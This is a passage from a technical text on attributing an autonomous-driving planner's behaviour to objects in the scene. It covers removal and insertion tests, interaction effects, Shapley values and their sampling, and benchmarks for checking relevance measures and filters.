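An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines four noisy results instead of two. If the runs are independent and each has 0.5 meters of noise, as before, the standard deviation rises from 0.71 meters to 1 meter. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the single effect takes twice as many conditions and twice as many runs per condition, or four times as many runs in total.

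The result also depends on what else is in the scene. If a third vehicle, C, approaches the same junction, the car loses 6 meters in all four conditions, and the interaction between A and B is 6 − 6 − 6 + 6 = 0, compared with −6 without C. The same problem arises in explaining other kinds of machine-learning models. The detector in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) measures each pair twice, once with the other inputs at their actual values and once with them at a neutral baseline. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) averages the two scores. For driving it's better to report both, since the average in this example, −3, would be wrong both with and without C.

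### Choosing which pairs to test

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Because the runs with no object and with one object can serve many pairs, testing all pairs among $n$ objects against an empty scene takes

$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

runs, before any repeats for noise. That is 121 runs for 15 objects and 529 for 32, the most in any of Panda and colleagues' scenes. Autoware, the open-source driving software that Lusvarghi and colleagues used, needs about 160 milliseconds to compute a plan, so 529 plans take about a minute and a half. Testing every possible combination of 32 objects would take more than 20 years.

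To start with fewer runs, the evaluator can measure both the leave-one-out and the add-one-in effect of every object, which takes 32 runs for 15 objects. If an object's two effects differ by more than the noise, it interacts with something, and the evaluator can then test its pairs. This screening can miss an object that has a negative interaction with one neighbor and an equally large positive one with another, because the two cancel. The evaluator can also use the scene's geometry to find candidates, such as objects that limit the same gap in traffic or block alternative ways around an obstacle.

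*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks* narrows its search with heredity, a rule under which a combination becomes a candidate only if smaller combinations within it have already qualified. If applied to add-one-in effects, a rule like this would skip the van and oncoming car as a pair, because neither reduces progress alone.

How much testing is necessary depends on how the planner combines the braking that each object requires. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that calculates the braking required for each object and applies the largest value. The paper proves that if no single added object would change this controller's action, adding all of them together won't either. This result doesn't hold for a planner that adds the values. If braking starts at 1 meter per second squared and two objects each require 0.6, the controller that uses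 the largest value doesn't brake, while the planner that adds them gets 1.2 and brakes.

Using the largest value doesn't prevent redundancy. If two objects each justify hard braking, removing one still leaves a reason to brake hard, so leave-one-out tests can miss both. Pham Cong and colleagues measured how this affects their system, which analyzes a low-resolution image first, then rechecks parts of it at higher resolution, including every object that would justify the current braking by itself. When they instead rechecked only objects whose individual removal changed the action, the share of initial errors that the system corrected, judged against a full high-resolution analysis, fell by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points on three datasets.

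They also looked for redundant pairs in PDM-Closed, a planner that scores candidate trajectories. Across 12,146 recorded scenes, they tested 214,532 pairs of objects in which removing either object alone did not change the plan. Removing both changed it for 198 pairs, or about one in 1,100. Those 198 pairs came from at most 1.6 percent of the scenes. This suggests such redundancy is rare in ordinary driving with this planner, but many of the tested pairs probably involve objects far from the car's path. The rate could be much higher at busy junctions, and the count excludes redundancy among three or more objects.

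### Adding one vehicle at a time in 10,000 scenarios

Lusvarghi and colleagues built their dataset entirely from add-one-in effects. They used one T-junction from the CARLA simulator, with no traffic lights, one lane in each direction, and no road users other than vehicles. A traffic simulator added 50 to 400 vehicles per square kilometer. In each of 10,000 scenarios, they gave a car running Autoware a random position, speed and destination, and had it plan on an empty road. They then gave it the position and future path of one nearby vehicle at a time and had it plan again. They defined each vehicle's relevance as the average displacement between the two five-second plans, and the values ranged from 0 to 10.4 meters.

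They trained a small model on these results to predict a vehicle's relevance without running the planner. Its typical error was 0.5 meters, and it took 0.9 milliseconds per vehicle.

Adding vehicles one at a time to an empty scene solves the problem of redundancy and is a good way to find every vehicle that could stop the car alone. Starting from an empty scene has also been said to remove all potential confounders, but B isn't a confounder in the usual sense, which is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The evaluator decides whether A is present at the junction, so B can't influence that. Removing A doesn't produce a spurious result, because B is a second sufficient reason for the car to wait.

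However, this approach can't detect effects that appear only when two vehicles are present together. Suppose two vehicles approach from different sides, and the car could pass before or after either one alone, but not with both there. Each vehicle alone might have almost no effect, so the dataset would record both as nearly irrelevant. The trained model can't correct this because its input describes only one other vehicle. Lusvarghi and colleagues list how objects affect each other's relevance as future work.

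The empty scene may not remove all influence of the other traffic either. Each vehicle's future path comes from the simulation with all the vehicles present. If a vehicle brakes for a queue in that simulation, Autoware still receives the braking path when that vehicle is alone on the road. The vehicle's measured relevance then partly reflects vehicles that are missing from the planner's input.

### Reliance spread over many objects

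A policy can also depend on a group of objects without depending noticeably on any one of them. This can happen when more than two objects are redundant. Panda and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights, each of which is a reason for the car to stop. Removing any one or two of them still leaves a reason to stop, so even testing every pair would show no effect. Panda and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of removing single objects.

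Another reason is that many small effects can add up. If each of 20 parked cars shortens the plan by 5 centimeters, every individual effect could be below the noise floor, yet the whole row shortens the plan by 1 meter. This requires no interaction between the cars, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Guo and colleagues' audit of SparseDrive suggests that objects with small individual effects can have a larger effect together. They used a geometric test to separate road users that could affect the car from irrelevant ones that could not. Removing one irrelevant road user changed the plan by an average of 0.005 on a relative scale, compared with 0.046 for a relevant one. Each frame had roughly 40 irrelevant road users, and removing all of them together changed the plan by about 0.11. If the group and individual figures use the same scale, the irrelevant group had more than twice the influence of an average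 relevant road user. The comparison doesn't show whether members of the group interact, because the individual figures give only the size of each change, and changes in different directions may partly cancel.

Guo and colleagues' method flags objects one at a time, so it can miss a group of objects that matter together but have little influence individually. It flagged 80 percent of the irrelevant objects they added to synthetic scenes, and nearly all the objects it missed had individual influence below the threshold. They leave a criterion for whole sets of objects to future work.

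### Removing whole groups

One remedy is to remove the whole group in one edit. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) removed road users one at a time and then all at once, and compared the change in the planned path with the model's attention to them. The opposite test adds the whole group to an empty scene. *H-Sets* (2026) describes a formula for image classifiers that gives the effect of a group $G$ as $f(G)-f(\varnothing)$. For the two vehicles at the junction, both tests give the correct total of 6 meters. If vehicle C is also there but the evaluator leaves it out of the group, removing A and B has no effect, while adding them to an empty road still has an effect of 6 meters. The evaluator therefore has to choose the group carefully, for example by including everything that could make the car stop.

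Removing many objects at once creates an unusual scene, which can itself change a model's output. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted every road user that human labelers had judged irrelevant, the prediction error changed by 0.131 meters on average across their models, almost as much as the 0.145 meters from deleting the relevant ones. On average, only 13 percent of road users were relevant, so deleting the irrelevant ones usually removed far more road users. When they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the change fell to 0.051 meters.

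The larger change may come partly from many small dependencies and partly from the rarity of nearly empty roads in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues also found that some predictions broke the rules of the road layout after such deletions, and suggest that the models had been using other vehicles to infer where cars could drive. Removing random groups of the same size from the same scene helps separate the effect of these particular objects from the effect of emptying the road.

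Once a group shows an effect, the evaluator still needs to find out which members are responsible. Removing each half of the group separately works for small effects that add up, but it can fail for redundant objects. If two redundant objects are in different halves, removing either half changes nothing. A better method is to start from the scene without the group and put the objects back one at a time. At the junction, putting either vehicle back makes the car wait again. With the van and the oncoming car, the behavior changes only when both are back, so the evaluator has to leave each object in place while adding the next.

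## Dividing the effect among objects with Shapley values

Removing a group of objects shows their combined effect, but not how much each one contributes. If we put them back one at a time, the effect we attribute to each depends on the order. At the junction, whichever vehicle returns first makes the car wait and seems to account for all 6 meters of lost progress, while the second seems to add nothing. The Shapley value averages each object's added effect over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players, and machine-learning researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its inputs.

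### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose a scene contains $n$ objects, and $f(S)$ is the outcome when the policy's input includes only the objects in the set $S$. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-f\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of objects that come before $i$ in that order. The evaluator starts from an empty scene, adds the objects in one order, and credits each object with the change that occurs when it arrives. The Shapley value is the object's average credit over all orders. Two objects have only two orders, so the junction and the parked van are quick to work out.

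| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Parked van | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit if A or the van arrives first | 6 m | 0 m | 0 m | 6 m |
| Credit if B or the oncoming car arrives first | 0 m | 6 m | 6 m | 0 m |
| Shapley value | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |

With two objects, an object's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out and add-one-in effects. With ten, each of those effects has a tenth of the weight in the average, and the rest goes to the object's effects in scenes that contain some but not all of the other objects.

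*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) lists the properties, or axioms, that make Shapley values a popular way to divide a total. The values add up to the difference between the full and the empty scene, here 6 meters (efficiency). Two objects that have the same effect in every combination get equal values (symmetry), and an object that never changes the outcome gets zero (dummy). The values for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the values for each (additivity), so an evaluator can compute them for several random seeds and average them. No other method of dividing the total has all four properties.

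That uniqueness holds only once the evaluator has chosen $f$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several definitions of $f$ in use, which can give very different Shapley values for the same model and input.

### Equal values in opposite situations

All four objects get 3 meters, although the two scenes should lead to opposite conclusions. At the junction, the policy's current plan would stay the same if it failed to detect either one of the vehicles. Behind the van, a policy that failed to detect the oncoming car would pull out in front of it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the van scene is one case of a general pattern. If the outcome changes only when every object is present, all the objects get equal shares, however different they are.

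The remedy is to report an interaction index as well. For a pair of objects, the Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction effect over all sets $S$ of the other objects:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)\Big].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of objects in $S$. With only two objects, the index equals the plain interaction effect. It is −6 meters at the junction, which indicates that the vehicles are redundant, and +6 meters behind the van, which indicates that the van and the oncoming car matter only together.

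*Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several such indices. The Shapley interaction index doesn't preserve the total, since the junction's two values and its index sum to 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 meters instead of 6. The Shapley–Taylor index preserves it by giving each vehicle its add-one-in effect of 6 meters and the pair −6. The two indices can also differ for the same pair. If a third vehicle blocks the same junction, the Shapley interaction index for A and B is −3 meters and the Shapley–Taylor index is −4, so an evaluator has to state which index they used.

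### Sampling the orders

Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every combination of objects, which means 1,024 versions of a scene with 10 objects and over a billion with 30. Autoware needs 160 milliseconds per plan, so it would take under three minutes for 10 objects and more than five years for 30. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) ran a climate model 16,384 times to get exact values for 14 factors. Autoware would take about 44 minutes to produce that many plans.

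For larger scenes, an evaluator can estimate the values from a random sample of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the objects.
2. Run the policy on the empty scene.
3. Add the objects in that order, and run the policy after each addition.
4. Credit each object with the change in the outcome when it arrived.
5. Repeat with new orders, and average each object's credits.

If the policy is deterministic, the empty and full scenes need only one run each, so $M$ orders take $M(n-1)+2$ runs. For 200 orders of 30 objects, that is 5,802 runs, or about 15 minutes with Autoware. The credits in every order sum to the full effect, so the estimates do too, even with only a few orders.

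The standard error of an object's value is $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of its credits. At the junction, vehicle A's credit is 6 or 0 meters with equal probability, so $s$ is 3 meters and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.3 meters. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Climate-model factor separation* also uses, provides a guarantee in advance. To keep every object's error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

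$$M \ge \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders, where $R$ is the width of the range in which the credits can fall. If credits lie between 0 and 6 meters, an error below 0.5 meters with 95 percent probability takes 432 orders for 10 objects and 511 for 30. The number of orders grows slowly with the number of objects, although each order also gets longer. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) allows for credits of either sign, which doubles the range and quadruples the number of orders.

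Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error. At the junction, A gets 6 meters in one order and 0 in the reverse, so a single pair gives the exact answer. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that one pair is enough whenever no more than two objects interact at a time. One pair isn't enough for three redundant vehicles. The order A, B, C and its reverse average to 3, 0 and 3 meters, while the true values are 2 meters each.

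*Climate-model factor separation* shows that pairing an order with its reverse reduces the error in an object's estimated credit only if the object's credits in the two orders are negatively correlated. Suppose the car waits only if at least two of three vehicles are present. The second vehicle added gets all the credit, and it is also second in the reverse order, so the pair is no more informative than a single order. In tests on regression models, *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) found that pairing often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast but helped little when the inputs were strongly correlated.

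### The outcome decides what the values mean

The outcome so far has been lost progress, but a different outcome can give completely different values for the same plans. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the right edge of the lane and a plastic bag lies at the left edge. The policy steers 1 meter away from either one if it is the only one in the input, and when both are, the two shifts cancel and the policy drives straight. The pedestrian is in the actual scene in every row of the table, whether or not the policy's input includes them.

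| In the policy's input | Plan | Displacement from the first plan | Clearance to the pedestrian | Error if the human driver moved 1 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Straight | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Pedestrian | 1 m left | 1 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| Bag | 1 m right | 1 m | −0.5 m | 2 m |
| Both | Straight | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Shapley value of the pedestrian | | 0 m | +1 m | −1 m |
| Shapley value of the bag | | 0 m | −1 m | +1 m |

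Displacement is measured without direction, so both objects get a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one moves the plan by a meter. The 2023 paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* constructs functions for which an input that matters to the prediction similarly gets a value of zero. It also gives cases in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero value.

Seeing the pedestrian increases clearance by a meter and seeing the bag reduces it by a meter, which is the result a safety engineer needs.

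Prediction error agrees with clearance here only because the human driver moved left. If the driver had gone straight, the errors would equal the displacements and both values would be zero. Prediction error also requires the recorded future, so an evaluator can't compute it for a staged scene that nobody has driven.

The Shapley values also depend on the scale of the outcome. If the outcome is whether the plan hits the pedestrian, the only collision occurs when the input contains the bag alone. The bag's value is then +0.5 collisions and the pedestrian's is −0.5, although neither the full scene nor the empty one leads to a collision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar differences in simple statistical models, where switching the outcome between a probability, its log odds and a yes-or-no decision changed the signs of some values and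 which input ranked first.

Noise affects displacement more than the other outcomes. Displacement is measured from the empty scene's plan, so it is zero for the empty scene by definition. With the single-sample noise calculated earlier, every other run ends about 0.89 meters away from that plan even if the policy ignores all the objects. The first object added in each order gets credit for this distance, so ten irrelevant objects would each have a Shapley value of about 0.09 meters. Noise affects signed outcomes such as clearance less, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

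Clearance can still credit an object for the wrong reason. The policy described earlier brakes for a roadside advertising sign exactly as it does for a pedestrian. If both are present, seeing either one raises the smallest clearance from −1.4 to 2.6 meters, so each gets half of the 4-meter gain. The sign earns its 2 meters because braking for it protects the pedestrian, but engineers shouldn't count on a sign being there. The interaction index of −4 meters shows that the policy has two redundant reasons to brake, but recognizing that only the pedestrian is a good reason requires knowledge of the scene.

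### What "absent" means

The evaluator must also decide what the policy receives in place of a missing object. Sundararajan and Najmi favor replacing each missing input with its value in a fixed baseline, which for driving could be an empty road. Anything outside the list of objects stays in the baseline and gets no credit. If the evaluator treats the oncoming car as part of the background, the parked van's value rises from 3 to 6 meters, because the van alone now determines whether the policy drives on or stops.

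*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a toy example of a self-driving vehicle that turns right at a junction, where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. One version of the vehicle follows the direction and chooses at random without it. Another turns right if it can see either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random. The two versions behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but their Shapley values differ. If a random choice has a 50 percent chance of being a right turn, the direction gets 0.5 in the first version, while the direction and the distance get 0.25 each in the second. The values therefore depend partly on behavior that never occurs when the full input is available.

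Some combinations of objects make unnatural scenes, which is also a problem when removing whole groups. Deleting a red light leaves a line of cars waiting for no reason, and deleting the first few cars leaves a queue that begins in the middle of the road. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values mislead partly because they count combinations that an explanation should leave out.

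Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of Shapley values that uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose a policy would stop for either a red light or the car waiting at it. Ordinary Shapley values split the credit equally, while the variant puts the light first and gives it all the credit. This avoids scenes in which a car waits at a missing light, but it also hides the policy's reliance on the car in front, which matters if the camera misses the light.

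### Interventional and conditional values

Researchers disagree about whether the stand-in for a missing input should depend on the inputs that remain. An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows why the choice matters. Suppose half the scenes in a dataset have both a crossing pedestrian and a crosswalk sign, and the other half have neither. A policy brakes for pedestrians and ignores the sign. Its outcome is 1 if it brakes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over the dataset is 0.5. In a scene with both objects, the outcome is 1, and the difference of 0.5 from the average is divided between the pedestrian and the sign.

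The interventional version draws the missing object's state at random from the whole dataset. The pedestrian gets 0.5 and the sign gets 0. The conditional version draws it only from scenes that match the known objects. If the sign is known to be there, the pedestrian must be too, so the expected outcome rises to 1. The pedestrian and the sign then get 0.25 each, although the policy would behave the same without the sign.

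Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct, because the inputs cause the model's output regardless of how they relate to each other in the world. This argument is convincing for measuring reliance, because a nonzero value for the sign would indicate a dependence that doesn't exist, and deleting an object from the input is itself an intervention.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the inputs relate to each other and can credit inputs that have no effect. The interventional version tests the model on combinations that don't occur in the data. They cite researchers who built discriminatory models that behaved differently on such combinations, which made the models look fair in a Shapley-based explanation. A driving policy that reacts strangely to half-empty scenes could produce misleading values even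 if nobody designed it to deceive.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional values are better for explaining a model and conditional values for learning about the world. In a test on loan data, they changed applicants' features in order of importance, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when the order came from interventional values. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional values identified more of those genes than interventional values did. Testing a driving policy resembles the loan case, so the reply supports interventional values, but it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural scenes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting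 them.

### Objections that apply to both versions

Splitting one object into two changes the values of the others. Suppose vehicle B at the junction is a truck with a trailer, and the detector lists them separately. If either part alone would make the car wait, three objects share the 6 meters and get 2 each. Vehicle A's value drops from 3 meters to 2, and the combined value of the truck and trailer rises from 3 to 4, although neither the road nor the policy has changed. Kumar and colleagues make this point about duplicate inputs to a statistical model. The evaluator can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what counts as one object, but there is no obviously correct way to divide a row of traffic cones or a group of pedestrians.

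They also object that people who ask for an explanation usually have one comparison in mind, while a Shapley value averages many. For example, vehicle A's value of 3 meters is the average of 0 and 6, but no single edit changes the outcome by 3 meters. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the detector misses A needs the leave-one-out effect, measured over enough time for B to leave the junction.

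An evaluator who samples orders already computes these individual comparisons, so they can keep them and report how widely an object's credits vary. An object whose credit is always 3 meters has the same average as one whose credit is 0 meters half the time and 6 meters the other half, but the two results describe different behavior. Evaluators also need to understand what the average means. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many of the data scientists misunderstood the output of a popular Shapley tool but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

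### Which road users improve a prediction

The first applications to traffic were to trajectory predictors. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) divided the accuracy of several such models between the predicted road user's own past motion and the neighboring road users. They removed a neighbor by cutting its connection to the predicted road user inside the model, and removed past motion by replacing it with a stationary track.

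On three standard datasets, including nuScenes, the predicted road user's own past had by far the largest Shapley value. The neighbors' contribution was close to zero, even though Makansi and colleagues used the highest value among the neighbors in each scene, which tends to exaggerate their importance. They also added random neighbors taken from other times or scenes, and these scored about the same as the real ones. Removing all interaction with neighbors left the average error of one model, Trajectron++, unchanged at 0.49 meters on nuScenes.

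The same method did find interactions in recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other. Without these interactions, Trajectron++'s error rose by 36 percent, and real players had clearly higher values than random ones. The near-zero values in traffic are therefore not just a failure of the method. The conclusions were the same with a different baseline, which replaced players with random ones instead of removing them.

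Makansi and colleagues warn that a small Shapley value may only mean that the model failed to learn an influence that exists. Small values may also result from the datasets, because most recorded traffic involves little interaction and can be predicted well by continuing the current motion.

In April 2026, Jost and colleagues reported a different pattern in newer predictors. They estimated each neighbor's value by sampling orders, with the outcome based on the probability the model assigned to the road user's actual path. They then ran each model with all neighbors, with only those whose values showed they helped, and with none. The table gives average errors in meters for the best of several predictions.

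| Model | Dataset | All neighbors | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

In QEANet, the effects of helpful and unhelpful neighbors partly cancel out. When Jost and colleagues added neighbors from most to least helpful, the error fell and then rose. The rise was much smaller on scenes from the training data, which suggests the model had memorized irrelevant details of those scenes.

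The middle figure is too optimistic, however, because choosing the helpful neighbors required knowing the true future. If ten neighbors each changed the error by 5 centimeters at random, five raising it and five lowering it, keeping only the five that lowered it would cut the error by 25 centimeters.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. MTR and EDA do much worse without neighbors, by 0.193 and 0.168 meters, but removing only the unhelpful neighbors barely improves them. The results for these two models cover only scenes with at most 24 road users, to limit computation.

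The set of neighbors that help is stable within one trained copy of QEANet, but agreement between five separately trained copies is close to chance. If each copy labeled neighbors as helpful or not by coin toss, all five would agree on only about 6 percent of them. Some of the disagreement could arise because the comparison uses only the sign of each value, so neighbors with tiny effects count as much as important ones. Noise in prediction can't explain it, because the signs were reproducible within one copy. An evaluator who retrains a model therefore has to compute the values again.

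### From accuracy to safety

Both groups divide prediction accuracy, so their values are not evidence about safety.

A few studies have applied Shapley values to safety outcomes, but for other purposes. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility for a crash among the road users involved. For each group of road users, it calculates how probable the crash would have been if that group had acted as safely as possible at a given moment while the others acted as they really did. It applies this method to three real accidents reconstructed in the CARLA simulator. The resulting values describe the drivers' actions, not which objects a planner relied on.

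*Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward among cooperating automated vehicles. Collisions occurred in 2 percent of its simulations when the reward was divided this way and in 14 percent when it was divided equally. This is evidence that Shapley values help coordinate vehicles, but not that they help explain a planner.

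Work on planners has so far used other attribution methods. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) traces the separate parts of a planner's driving score to features inside the network. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for the image regions that three planners need to reproduce their plans on nuScenes. They used displacement as the outcome, then tested whether the pattern of important regions predicts danger. Three statistics describing how concentrated those regions are within and across the cameras ranked a plan with a collision above one without in 77 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Statistics about the number and positions of visible objects did so in only 55 to 64 percent. This could help flag risky plans, but it doesn't identify which objects the planner needs to see to avoid a collision.

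None of these studies divides a planner's clearance or collision risk among the objects in its input. For a policy that reads an object list, this would be straightforward in open loop. With ten objects, an evaluator would generate a plan for each of the 1,024 subsets and compare it with the positions of all ten objects, including those hidden from the policy. A closed-loop version with collisions as the outcome needs far more computation. An object's credit in each order is −1, 0 or 1 collisions, so after 200 orders, or 2,200 simulated drives, the standard error of its average credit could still be as high as 7 percentage points. That could be too imprecise to detect an object whose visibility prevents one crash in 20 drives.

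## Testing whether a measure tracks safety-relevant reliance

An evaluator can compute a displacement, a clearance gain or a Shapley value for any policy, and the result looks equally precise whether or not it identifies the objects that matter for safety. To check the measure, the evaluator needs information from another source about what the policy relies on, or should rely on.

An evaluator can deliberately give a policy a bad habit and see whether the measure detects it. They can also compare the measure with the physics of the scene, which limits what could affect the car, or with the judgment of people who have watched the scene. Another test is whether the measure predicts how the policy will behave in other scenes.

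### Planting a known shortcut

A shortcut is a reaction to something that merely accompanied the right action in the training data. Guo and colleagues built two shortcuts into a simulated planner and tested it on 400 simple scenes, split almost evenly among sunny, rainy and night conditions. The scenes contain vehicles and pedestrians that call for braking, and trees that don't. About half also have a mailbox, and 40 percent have a billboard. The planner brakes for the real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. Because Guo and colleagues wrote the planner, they know which objects it relies on spuriously, about 265 of roughly 1,800.

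One study compared four rules for flagging objects. The first uses an object's influence, which is how much the plan changes when that object is removed, divided by the largest such change for any object in the scene.

| Rule for flagging an object | Spurious objects found | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| High influence on the plan | 92% | 34% |
| Low physical relevance | 91% | 19% |
| High influence that varies with the weather | 20% | 11% |
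| High influence and low physical relevance | 89% | 95% |

Flagging by influence alone produces about 720 flags, about 240 of them correct. The false flags are mostly vehicles and pedestrians that the planner is right to brake for. Plan change therefore detects reliance in this test, but it doesn't show whether the reliance is justified.

Neither of the other two rules works on its own. The low-relevance rule wrongly flags the trees, which the planner ignores. The weather rule misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them everywhere. It also wrongly flags pedestrians because the planner sensibly drives more cautiously around them at night.

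The combined rule does well partly because the planted habits are strong. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with other versions of the planner and summarized both percentages in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The combined rule scored 0.92 on the standard planner and 0.96 on one with stronger habits, but only 0.61 on one with weaker habits. A measure that does well on strong habits may therefore miss subtler flaws.

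Planting the same shortcut at several strengths is therefore better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) did this with image-recognition models, at 11 levels from 0 to 100 percent. As a model relied more on the shortcut, it relied less on the real content of the images, and a good measure should register that decline. The paper's proposed measure correlated with this change at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A driving version could increase how hard the planner brakes for mailboxes in steps and check that the measured reliance rises at each one.

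### What the physical-relevance score contains

Guo and colleagues calculate an object's physical relevance from the output of the policy's own detector:

$$r = c\cdot\max(o,u)\cdot w, \qquad u = \max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{T_{\max}}\right).$$

$c$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and $o$ measures how much the object and its expected movement overlap the strip of road ahead of the car. The urgency $u$ rises toward 1 as the time to collision (TTC) shrinks, and is 0 if the car and the object will never meet or if the TTC exceeds the limit $T_{\max}$. The weight $w$ depends on the kind of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

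The flagging score is the object's influence multiplied by $1-r$, and the rule flags an object if the result is above 0.5. Objects with a relevance of 0.6 or more are exempt, however strongly they affect the plan. (The full formula also includes a term for how much an object's influence varies between conditions, but it plays no part in the 400-scene test.)

Suppose a mailbox stands well clear of the road and has an influence of 0.8. Its overlap and urgency are 0, so its relevance is 0, its flagging score is 0.8, and the rule flags it. A stopped car in the lane, detected with 90 percent confidence, has full overlap and, if its weight is 1, a relevance of 0.9, so the rule never flags it.

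A red traffic light in place of the mailbox would also have a relevance of 0, because it stands beside the road and will never collide with the car. A policy that correctly stops for the light would therefore appear to be wrongly reacting to an irrelevant object. The same problem affects stop signs and speed limit signs. Neither the 400 scenes nor the real-world audit by Guo and colleagues would reveal it, because the scenes contain no traffic lights or signs and the audit covers only detected road users.

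The 400 scenes are also a favorable test because the simulated planner's justified braking depends on time to collision and on whether a vehicle is entering the car's path, which are the main components of the relevance score. The test shows that the combined rule works if this definition of relevance is right, but it can't show that the definition is right for real roads.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which an object is active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. For example, a green light is active when the car is moving because of it. An object is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step onto a crosswalk. Every other object is a distractor.

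This definition handles traffic lights correctly and includes hazards that don't yet affect the plan. But applying it takes judgment. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft the classifications for each scene, and human reviewers corrected at least one item in 46 percent of 3,189 drafts.

### A stability test that a filter cannot fail

Guo and colleagues also use their flags to build a filter that hides the flagged objects from the policy before it plans. To test whether the filter makes the policy steadier, they delete irrelevant objects from the scene and measure how much the plan changes. The stability score is 1 minus the average change, so a plan that never changes scores 1.

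The stability score depends on which objects the evaluator deletes. Suppose the filter hides every object with a relevance below 0.2 from the policy, and the test then deletes those same objects. The policy never received them, so its plan can't change, and the score is exactly 1.00. Guo and colleagues got this score for all four versions of their planner.

The filter would get the same score even if the relevance formula were badly wrong. If the formula rated a cyclist in the car's path as irrelevant, the filter would remove the cyclist from the policy's input. Deleting the cyclist in the test would then leave the plan unchanged, so the filter would get a perfect stability score even though the plan would drive the car into the cyclist.

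Their inserted-object test avoids this overlap. The evaluator adds one new object, well clear of the car's path, and runs the whole procedure of flagging, filtering and planning with and without it. The evaluator chooses the object by its position, not its relevance score. Nobody could have adjusted the flags to suit it, because it wasn't in the original scene. Hiding more of the original objects doesn't automatically raise the score either, since the filter acts on them in both runs.

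| Filter | Stability when deleting low-relevance objects | Stability when inserting an object | Share of objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | – |
| Hides every low-relevance object | 1.00 | 0.99 | 67% |
| Hides only flagged objects | 0.98 | 0.97 | 13% |

The two tests give similar results for this planner, so the flawed one was only slightly misleading here. It was most misleading for the planner with stronger habits, which most needed testing. For that planner, the score of the filter that hides only flagged objects drops from 0.99 to 0.92 when the evaluator switches to inserted objects.

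The inserted-object test can't detect a filter that hides too much, because a filter that hid every object, including pedestrians, would also produce a perfectly steady plan. Guo and colleagues therefore changed a relevant object, for example by making the vehicle ahead brake, and counted how often the plan changed in the right direction. The rate was 69 percent without a filter and with either filter in the table. It fell to 17 percent with a filter that hides everything with high influence.

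On these two tests together, hiding every low-relevance object works slightly better than hiding only the flagged ones. Guo and colleagues object that the planner already ignored 72 percent of the objects this filter hides, so the filter doesn't identify the planner's faults. That objection is fair if the purpose is diagnosis. For someone who only wants a steadier planner, the stronger objection is that the filter would hide red lights if they were in its input.

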